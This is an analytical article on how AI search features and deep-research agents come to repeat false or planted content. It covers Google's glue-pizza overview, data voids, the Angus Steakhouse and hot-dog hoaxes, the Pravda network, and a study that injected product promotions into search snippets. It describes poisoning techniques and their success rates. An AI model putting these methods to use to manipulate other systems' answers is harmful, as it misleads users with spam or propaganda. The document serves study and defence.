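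The last chance to catch the joke came when the model wrote the answer. Its training data must have contained plenty of evidence that glue isn't food. But Google designed the feature to stay close to the retrieved pages, which reduces invented falsehoods but makes the model more likely to repeat false claims from those pages. The summary also left out clues to the joke that readers of the thread would have seen, such as the username and the commenter's promise that glue would add "a little unique flavor".

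### Google's explanation

In her post, Reid blamed some of the errors on data voids, topics on which little serious writing exists. Her example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website, and the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question", she wrote.

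She put the glue answer in a different category, with overviews that used "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. She praised forums for their first-hand information but said they sometimes produce "less-than-helpful advice", such as the glue tip. This distinction fits the evidence, because good answers to the pizza query were available.

Reid announced more than a dozen technical changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries and "limited the inclusion of satire and humor content". It also cut back on user-generated content in answers that "could offer misleading advice". It restricted overviews for queries where they hadn't proved helpful, and added further restrictions for health queries.

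Overviews may also have become much less common. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that the marketing company BrightEdge measured a fall from 84% of searches to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said BrightEdge's queries weren't representative.

### How rare the errors were

Google repeatedly described the queries behind the mistakes as uncommon. That is fair for the query about eating rocks, but cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary problem that people had discussed on at least two forums. Reid also wrote that many screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, but the glue answer wasn't among them.

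Her most specific figure was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure covers overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it would exclude most factual mistakes.

She also claimed that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows a passage from a web page above the results, but she gave no accuracy rate for either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined both on 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy. Health and wellness sites were the most common sources for both, though snippets linked to commercial sources more often. Similar sources don't guarantee similar accuracy, so this only weakly supports Google's claim.

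The best-known independent test of accuracy came almost two years after the post. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. At a 9% error rate, 7 million answers would include 630,000 wrong ones, and hardly any of them would have to violate a content policy.

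Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026), Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a version that Google corrected. This deals with the first objection but not the second. The Times article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is much less reliable, because it applies the error rate on these hard questions to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, many of which produce no overview.

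Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the overviews' claims. The Times article states that 37% of correct answers contained unsupported information in October and 56% in February. Webb's post gives the same percentages for a comparison of only 158 queries, but as shares of all overviews. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. In a larger set of 1,609 queries answered with Gemini 3, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

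However, checking that a linked page supports a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. The glue advice would have passed this check because the Reddit comment did recommend glue.

### The same answer from news coverage

In June 2024 the developer Colin McMillen found that Google was still recommending glue to people who searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", according to 9to5Google. This time the overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The publication's reporter Katie Notopoulos had made a glue pizza, as Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* describes. The Verge got the same result and also found the advice in a featured snippet. Google apparently switched the overview off soon afterwards, since neither 9to5Google nor Fortune's reporters could reproduce it.

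The new query made the error more likely. Its wording presupposes that glue belongs on pizza and leaves only the amount to be found, and before May a search for that amount would have turned up almost nothing. The news stories filled this data void with dozens of pages containing the words "glue" and "pizza" and a specific quantity, and a story that mocks the advice can match the query as well as one that recommends it.

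Comparing sources would have worked less well this time, because all the articles repeated a figure from one comment. Google's new limits on forum content and humour were also poorly suited to the problem, since Business Insider is neither a forum nor a satirical site. The featured snippet shows that the problem came partly from how Google selected passages, which it had been doing long before AI Overviews.

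A query's wording still affects overviews. Over one week in January 2026, researchers at Queensland University of Technology compared neutrally worded searches with ones a conspiracy theorist might type, according to ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie*. For 15-minute cities, a planning idea that some people regard as a surveillance plot, the conspiratorial wording sometimes produced overviews with claims about monitoring and controlling residents. The overviews generally rejected the older theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme. Google replied that it tries to match web content to the words in the query for overviews, as it does in ordinary search.

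### The Reddit licences

The glue answer was especially embarrassing because Google had recently agreed to pay Reddit for its users' posts. The agreement was made in February 2024 and costs Google $60 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users to Eat Glue*. News reports described it as a licence to train AI on the posts. Reddit made a similar deal with OpenAI in May, about a week before the glue answer spread. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promoted the site as an archive of "authentic, relevant, and always up-to-date human conversations".

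There is no evidence that the licence caused the error, although 404 Media's headline suggests it did. Reddit threads had appeared in Google's search results for years, and many people added "Reddit" to their searches to find them. A licence for the whole archive covers jokes as well as advice, and Google still has to tell them apart. Some Reddit users reacted to the February deal by discussing how to plant fake posts, but the glue comment was written about a decade earlier.

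### AI Overviews in late 2026

AI Overviews now have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of how many searches produce an overview vary widely. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sport. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives figures from the analytics companies Similarweb and Semrush, and the site's November round-up gives a much higher figure.

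| Searches | Date in 2026 | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches, Xu and colleagues | March–April | 13.7% |
| Questions among those searches | March–April | 64.7% |
| Similarweb estimate | July | about 43% |
| Semrush estimate | July | about 48% |
| Health questions, Agnoli and colleagues | September | 96.4% |
| Search Engine Roundtable | November report | over 80% |

Some of the spread may reflect growth during the year, but the type of query also matters, because Overviews appear far more often for full questions than for a few keywords.

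Measured quality also depends on the questions asked. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare them with the linked pages. The pages supported about 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a linked page, and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with each other. The supported share was higher for health, at 94.8%, but only 74 of the overviews were about health.

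Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health questions. They submitted 3,611 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations, and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Their questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches. They also checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited.

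Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. As the glue answer suggests, accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text.

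Google hasn't excluded forums from its overviews. Xu and colleagues found that social and user-generated platforms supplied 14.2% of the links in overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results for the same searches. Reddit supplied 0.87% of the overview links, or about 530. These figures are consistent with Google's promise to limit user-generated content, but without a comparable count from before May 2024, we can't tell whether Google's changes caused the difference. The share of overview links from social and user-generated platforms ranged from 9.3% for climate to 28.9% for beauty and fashion, and was 10.7% for health. On Oumi's factual questions, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources.

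Xu and colleagues checked claims without the text of Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, because automated tools often can't access them reliably. If those sites supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that linked to them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Without that text, the audit would also count both a Reddit joke and good advice from the same thread as unsupported, unless another linked page contained them.

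## A steakhouse joke, a hot-dog hoax and a propaganda network

The glue comment was an old joke that Google's system happened to find. Since then, people have deliberately tried to change AI answers by publishing anything from one web page to several million. Their success seems to have depended less on how much they published than on how much others had already written about the subject.

### Angus Steakhouse

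In October 2024, members of the Reddit forum r/london began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain with five restaurants in the tourist districts of central London. They hoped AI systems would send visitors there instead of to places locals liked. Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google’s AI to Keep Tourists Out* traces the campaign to a thread complaining that influencers had ruined the Black Pig, a Borough Market sandwich seller that now had a queue of more than 200 people. Commenters recommended Angus Steakhouse instead, and at least five more threads with mock rave reviews appeared over a few days.

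The posters were open about their purpose. One hoped that AI would learn from the thread's "ringing endorsement" and direct tourists to the chain. Some readers reported one of the posts as spam, but a note, apparently from the forum's moderators, said it would stay up because it broke no rules. *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can’t sleepwalk into a world* (Coffey, 2024) quotes the note in full. It also called Angus the best steakhouse in London, so the moderators, who would normally remove coordinated posts, seem to have joined in.

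The introduction to Coffey's column claims that the posters were "playing Google for a fool and winning", but she describes no search that shows this. Reporters who tried the searches found the new threads among Google's ordinary results, but did not find the joke in an AI Overview. This is only weak evidence that the joke failed, because Google doesn't show an overview for every search and the reporters looked while the threads were still new. Nobody appears to have published a later check. Visitor numbers wouldn't show whether the joke worked either, since tourists already kept the chain in business.

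The posters were also competing with decades of writing about London's steak restaurants by critics and in guidebooks and review sites, so a system looking for five passages on the best steak in London would have had a huge number to choose from.

### One page about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, chose a subject with no competing pages. In February 2026, after a search specialist told him how easily people could manipulate AI answers, he spent about 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist and put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs. Below him he listed invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. He published the page on his personal website, so it had no votes or replies, and no moderator could remove it.

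The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain's account of what happened next. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Claude wasn't fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

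The title of Schneier's post is misleading. The page was so new that the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web, not in their training data.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's figures for interest in the subject are a flat line. Those figures measure searches, not how much has been written, but both were close to zero here, so Germain had found a data void.

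The test shows that one page can be enough to fool a chatbot, but it didn't measure how often that happens. One person ran it, on a subject he had made up, with questions that closely matched his page. Germain says that his website gets little traffic, but search engines may still trust a BBC journalist's site more than a stranger's. Claude's result is also hard to interpret because, as Gizmodo points out, the model may have been more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

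### Attempts to repeat the hoax

Germain tried again with a page about imaginary traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, reproduced the result by searching for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping". Google's overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning at once.

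Katie Notopoulos, the Business Insider reporter who had made the glue pizza, was less successful. She published an article that put her first in a later hot-dog contest, but the AI system still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his page had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated its claims, even though the BBC article said they were false. Notopoulos's article also had to compete with that coverage, which did not exist when Germain published his page.

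Publicity soon changed some of the answers. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and, after more questions, called Germain's title fake news. On 25 February a reader of Schneier's blog posted a Grok answer that called the ranking deliberately fake. But the newsletter The Donut (2026) reported on 24 February that the hoax had still worked on AI Overviews late the night before. These results may conflict because the questions were worded slightly differently, or because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.

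In the glue case, Google took its second wrong answer from an article about the first. Coverage of the hot-dog hoax seems to have helped more often than it hurt, perhaps because so many of the new pages said directly that the contest was invented. Google and OpenAI may also have corrected this answer by hand, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Germain says both companies told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google extended its definition of spam in May 2026 to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". This gives Google clearer grounds for acting against such pages, but it still has to recognise them, and it has little to compare a page with when nobody else has covered the subject.

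### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes on a far larger scale. It is a group of websites that copy pro-Russian material from state media, officials and influencers, often in machine translation. It is unrelated to the websites that use the older Pravda.ru address. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network.

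NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 150 of these sites, aimed at 49 countries, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard also cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or some 3.6 million a year.

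Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". As evidence for this, NewsGuard cites a January 2025 speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI".

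The speech shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators share it. Low readership fits the theory, but it would also fit a cheap automated operation whose poor content attracts few readers. The people who run Russian campaigns also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since doing so helps justify their budgets.

### Why two audits found such different rates

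NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots from the same companies and found that they repeated false claims 5% of the time (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

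| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The audits' results differ much less on how often chatbots linked to Pravda pages than on how often they repeated Pravda's claims. This suggests that the chatbots found Pravda pages at fairly similar rates, and that most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked their questions and scored the answers.

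NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each claim. One was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one tried to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The overall rate combines all three, so a third of the answers came from prompts that a propagandist might use. Those answers are relevant to misuse but are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

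NewsGuard's scoring was also stricter. It counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. If a chatbot described a supposed scandal in detail and then added that readers should treat the reports carefully, NewsGuard would probably count this as a failure and Alyukov and colleagues probably wouldn't. There is a good case for the stricter rule, because a reader may remember the scandal and forget the caveat. But a rate based on it can overstate the share of answers that endorsed a falsehood.

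Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure claims and for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme. NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the two audits' results for the four companies that appear in both. This matters because failure rates differed a lot between chatbots. Based on the percentages that Alyukov and colleagues report, Gemini produced 14 of the 21 failures in their audit, and the other three chatbots together failed in only about 2% of answers.

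Unfair prompts don't explain all of the result, though. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact and cited Pravda articles. The claim came from a video that a Russian influence operation had staged. Six chatbots accepted the false premise of another question, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

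NewsGuard's evidence that the Pravda network caused the false answers is weaker. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's stories, including some that debunked them. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link. Two of the chatbots never show sources, so they may have used Pravda pages without linking to them. But the network copies its stories from other sites, and a chatbot could have found the same claims there.

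An earlier NewsGuard audit, from July 2024, found that chatbots repeated claims from Dougan's fake local news sites 32% of the time, almost the same rate as for the Pravda claims. Both numbers may therefore mainly reflect how chatbots handle false Russian stories under NewsGuard's method, whoever publishes them. NewsGuard wrote that the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but its Pravda audit found links to only 92 different articles.

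The Harvard study is small. Alyukov and colleagues collected all their answers on one day, in English, from Manchester and Bern. They put each of the 13 prompts to each chatbot eight times, and repeated answers tend to agree, so the 416 answers provide less information than 416 independent ones would. The repetition also showed how much chance affects a single test. Two Gemini answers to the same prompt disagreed 17% of the time about whether the false claim was true, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

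Of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, only four used the link to support a false claim. But just one of the other 30 explicitly warned that the site was a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of conflicting reports.

The wording of a question alone can affect which sources chatbots cite. In a later study described by The Insider, chatbots cited Russian government sites, or sites linked to Russian intelligence or disinformation, in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for openly manipulative ones. The study counted many more sites than the Pravda network, so its percentages aren't comparable with either audit's.

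### Links on Wikipedia and X

The network's links have also appeared on two sites where users check one another's work. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia and found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The links were on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together 79% of the total, while the English edition had 133.

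These counts don't show how many of the pages contained false claims. Many of the links supported biographies, timelines of the war or details of military equipment. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, the articles with these links often documented Russian military losses, which is not a typical pro-Kremlin theme. DFRLab suggests that the links were part of a strategy but doesn't identify who added them. An editor looking for a source on a local event in Crimea could have used one of the sites without knowing about the network.

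X users can write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 notes that referred to the network's sites between late 2023 and early 2025. Most cited the sites to debunk them. About 110 gave counter-evidence and about 45 mentioned Russian propaganda, so counting links alone would be misleading.

Links on Wikipedia could still help the network, because they lend it credibility and give search engines another way to find its pages. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* that hundreds of other pages link to the network. But ISD also found that popular models rarely cite it. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Wikipedia links changed a chatbot's answer.

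### Pravda articles in training data

An audit of chatbots that search the web can't show whether the network has affected the models' weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined this separately and found that Common Crawl had saved 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site by November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site makes its articles easy to collect by giving crawlers a complete list of its pages.

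Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab still predicts that they will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Such an effect is more plausible for an obscure claim than for a well-covered war.

DFRLab couldn't test this prediction. It needed a large, openly available model that hadn't yet been trained to be a chatbot. It chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

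It therefore tried older propaganda, giving the model the opening sentence of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model completed an RT article from January 2023, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times during 2023. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a different Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.

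Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Either way, an article's presence in Common Crawl isn't enough to make a model recite it. Memorising the RT article also doesn't show that a chatbot would endorse it, because a model can recite a text when given its first sentence and still reject the text's claims when asked about them.

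A site's design can also keep a campaign's articles out of Common Crawl. DFRLab looked at sites run by a group of Chinese public relations firms. These sites load their articles with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl doesn't run such scripts, so the saved pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

In January 2026 NewsGuard reported that 11 AI tools repeated false claims on controversial news topics more than 28% of the time. That audit wasn't specific to the Pravda network, so it doesn't settle the dispute about Pravda.

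### Data voids as an explanation

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain why chatbots cite Pravda at all. They asked chatbots about three widely debunked claims, five claims from NewsGuard's audit and five obscure claims that appeared in Pravda stories and were too minor for anyone to have debunked. If the volume of Pravda's articles were enough to influence chatbots, Pravda links should have appeared for all three groups, but they counted none for the widely debunked claims. The amount of competing text could also explain the results of the other attempts.

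| Attempt | Planted text | Competing text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Steakhouse | At least six threads | Decades of restaurant reviews | Appeared in search results, but not in AI Overviews when reporters checked |
| Hot-dog ranking | One page | Practically none | Google and ChatGPT repeated it within a day |
| Hula-hooping police | One page | Practically none | An AI Overview repeated it |
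| Notopoulos's contest | One article | Germain's page and the coverage of it | Failed |
| Pravda, widely debunked claims | Part of a network of millions of articles | Many reliable reports | 0 of 96 answers linked to Pravda |
| Pravda, NewsGuard's claims | Same network | Some fact-checks | 14 of 160 answers linked to Pravda |
| Pravda, obscure claims | Same network | Very little | 20 of 160 answers linked to Pravda |

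False text is likely to get through where there is a void, but somebody still has to write it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject rather than concentrating on obscure ones. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without targeting them, because it will be the only site to translate some minor stories into English. Lawfare treats voids and deliberate grooming as parts of the same problem, which seems more accurate than choosing between them.

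Similar wording may also explain some of these results. The obscure prompts closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, and Germain's questions closely followed the title of his page, so both searches would have matched the planted text well even if other pages had existed. Researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of the lack of other pages by rewording the questions while the web stays the same, or by keeping the wording and adding reliable pages.

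Data voids also don't explain why chatbots give different answers when the same void affects them all. Nearly all the Pravda links in the Harvard study came from Copilot, and Google and ChatGPT repeated the hot-dog ranking while Claude didn't. The choice of search engine and the developer's rules about sources must matter too.

In the study that The Insider describes, chatbots cited Russian-linked sources in 28.5% of answers about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of those about war crimes or refugees. A shortage of text doesn't obviously explain this result, because people have written an enormous amount about NATO, though the particular questions may have been obscure. Some of the citations may also have been appropriate, since an answer about how Russia sees NATO could reasonably quote the Russian government.

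With that last defence, the data-void explanation could fit almost any result, because it is easy to call a question a void after a chatbot has got it wrong. Alyukov and colleagues didn't measure how many reliable pages existed for each prompt. A fair test would count those pages first, plant similar harmless pages on many subjects and ask each question many times. If the planted pages changed answers as often on subjects with many reliable pages as on subjects with few, data voids would be the wrong explanation. Evidence that chatbots repeated a claim just as often after several reliable pages had corrected it would also weaken the explanation.

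In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put NewsGuard's questions about the burned effigy and Truth Social to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both rejected the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. This small retest is consistent with fact-checks having filled a gap in reliable information, but the chatbots had also changed since March, and NewsGuard never disclosed whether these two were among those that had failed.

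## One edited page and the reports of deep-research agents

The hot-dog hoax worked because nobody else had written about the subject. A single edited page can also mislead a deep-research agent, even though the agent runs many web searches for each question and writes a long, cited report from dozens of sources, which should make it harder to fool. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, May 2026, later revised) describes simulations in which adding about 13 words to the search snippet of one page put an invented product into 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the system.

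### How these agents work

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep-research agent's work into four stages. In the planning stage, the agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. In the retrieval stage, it sends the queries to a search engine and opens some of the results. It then weighs the evidence, which includes removing duplicates and deciding what to believe when sources conflict. Finally, it writes the report. The agent goes back and forth between planning and retrieval, because what it reads affects what it searches for next. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, which can visit hundreds of pages in anywhere from a few minutes to tens of minutes.

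The agent's queries change from one run to the next even when the question stays the same, so an outsider can't predict which searches a page with planted text would have to match. This protects the user only if different queries lead to different pages.

The Cornell team studied three openly available systems. STORM simulates researchers with three different perspectives, who each ask questions over three rounds. Co-STORM simulates experts discussing the topic with one another. OmniThink builds a branching map of the topic, then writes each section of the report from the few passages that best match that section. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

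### Different wordings, same pages

Zhang and colleagues started with 16 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling a Comcast internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. They had GPT-5.1 rephrase each question ten times, varying things such as formality and urgency, and recorded every page that the three systems retrieved for the resulting 176 questions. In the table, a page "recurs" if a system retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic.

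| System | Pages per question | Share that was UGC | UGC pages that recurred | Most questions sharing one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 | 13 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 | 16 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 | 11 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the user-generated pages. OmniThink retrieved the page that recurred most, a YouTube video comparing two vacuum cleaners, for all 11 questions about them. Anyone who could change the text on such a page could reach OmniThink users who asked about those vacuum cleaners, even if they phrased the question differently.

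That example is less surprising because the 11 questions were all versions of "Roomba i3 vs dyson v15 which is better", and a search engine should return similar pages for similar questions. The study shows that rewording a question gives little protection, but machine-written rephrasings don't fully capture how real users differ in their budgets, circumstances and reasons for asking.

Recurrence also depended on the topic. STORM retrieved 48 recurring UGC pages about cancelling Comcast's service but only one about weight-loss supplements, and the other two systems found none about supplements. Health authorities and other established sites probably supplied most of the supplement results. Of the 181 UGC pages that recurred in STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred in both. STORM and Co-STORM share a search engine and some of their code, so agents built on a different search engine might overlap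 less.

### What Gemini and OpenAI cited

The team also put the 176 questions to two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research. Outsiders can't see which pages these products retrieve, so the team counted the links in the finished reports.

Gemini's reports contained 5,157 citations, and 12.1% of them were to user-generated content (UGC). OpenAI's contained 748, of which three (0.4%) were to UGC: two articles on Medium and one on Wikipedia. Gemini cited the same YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service in its answers to 19 questions, whereas OpenAI's agent never cited the same UGC page for two questions on a topic. Gemini had more chances to repeat a page, because it averaged 29 citations per report and OpenAI's agent averaged four, but the length of the reports doesn't explain the difference in percentages.

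Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI probably filters its sources for quality. If so, a developer can keep most forum posts out of its agent's citations. But OpenAI's agent may still read Reddit threads it doesn't cite, and those threads can influence its reports. Gemini's 12.1% is only indirect evidence of a risk, because it means that an edited page could reach Gemini's reports, but not that Gemini would repeat what someone had added to the page.

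### Adding a sentence to the search results

To test whether agents would repeat such text, the team simulated the edits without posting anything online. They placed software between each agent and the search engine. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added a sentence to the end of that page's snippet. Otherwise, the agent received the normal results.

The sentences promoted invented products and businesses. In one run, the team asked Co-STORM about Mexican restaurants near Austin and added a recommendation for an invented one, Sol Azteca, to a snippet from the Reddit forum r/austinfood. The report began with Matt's El Rancho, a real restaurant, but further down called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and linked to the Reddit page.

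Zhang and colleagues recorded three outcomes for each run. Exposure means the search engine returned the chosen page, so the agent received the planted sentence. Citation means the report linked to the page. Mention means the report named the invented product. An agent can cite a Reddit thread for something an honest user wrote without mentioning the product, so a citation doesn't show that the planted sentence had any effect. A mention is better evidence, although it may be anything from the top recommendation to a passing reference.

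Reports mentioned a product only if the agent had been exposed to it, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307.

| System | Exposed | Cited, if exposed | Mentioned, if exposed | Mentioned, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
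| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's introduction correctly describes 38% to 51% as the mention rate among exposed runs, which is the fourth column of the table. The abstract instead reports that agents cited the planted content in 38% to 51% of reports, and Luo and colleagues repeat this.

Even the last column doesn't cover all 176 questions, because the team counted only runs for which it had assigned a page to edit. Co-STORM's percentages are consistent with 127 such runs, of which 77 were exposed and 39 of those mentioned the product. If the other 49 questions had no suitable page, the product would have appeared in about 22% of Co-STORM's reports on all 176 questions.

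Editing more pages usually raised the overall mention rate. When up to three pages were edited per topic, the rate rose to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Editing every retrieved page from the most common forum raised STORM's rate further, to 51.4%. For OmniThink, this increased exposure but lowered the overall mention rate to 20.0%, compared with editing up to three pages.

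People have written a great deal about most of these subjects, including dating apps and Mexican food in Austin, so they were not data voids. The planted words made up only 0.1% to 3.1% of the text that the searches returned in a typical exposed run. But competing text offers less protection here than it did against the Pravda network's false claims, because a list of recommendations can include another name without contradicting the rest. Praise for Matt's El Rancho, for example, doesn't contradict praise for Sol Azteca, and because Sol Azteca is fictitious, it has no bad reviews to offset the planted praise.

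### How realistic the simulation was

Some features of the test made the planted text more likely to succeed than a real comment would be. Most importantly, the software always put the planted sentence in the search snippet. A search engine shows only a couple of dozen words from a page, and these might never include a new comment at the bottom of a long Reddit thread. The rates in the table assume that the snippet includes the comment.

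The team also used most of the test questions to prepare the planted text. A language model wrote a promotional paragraph for each topic, rewrote it with access to 80% of that topic's questions, and then shortened it. The team argues that an attacker doesn't need to know how users will phrase their questions. That may be true, but this experiment gave the attacker most of the phrasings. Comparing the results for those questions with the results for the remaining 20% would show how much that helped.

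It is also not entirely clear whether each result represents a single edit to a single page. An earlier version of the paper describes the target in one place as the page that recurred most across the topic, and in another as the page that recurred most for each question. If the team chose a page for each question, covering a whole topic would sometimes take more than one edit.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman explains that a short passage can be particularly convincing to a language model if it closely matches the query. This may lead agents to favour a planted sentence that resembles the question, but it would equally help an honest comment that answered the question directly.

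### Why some topics and systems were more resistant

The agents saw the planted sentence more often on some topics than on others. The chosen pages came up often for dating apps and cable companies, because people discuss both at length on Reddit, but hardly ever for the two supplement topics, where few user-generated pages recurred.

There were also large differences in what happened after exposure. The table shows how often the exposed runs mentioned the invented product or business.

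| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Which cryptocurrency to buy | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
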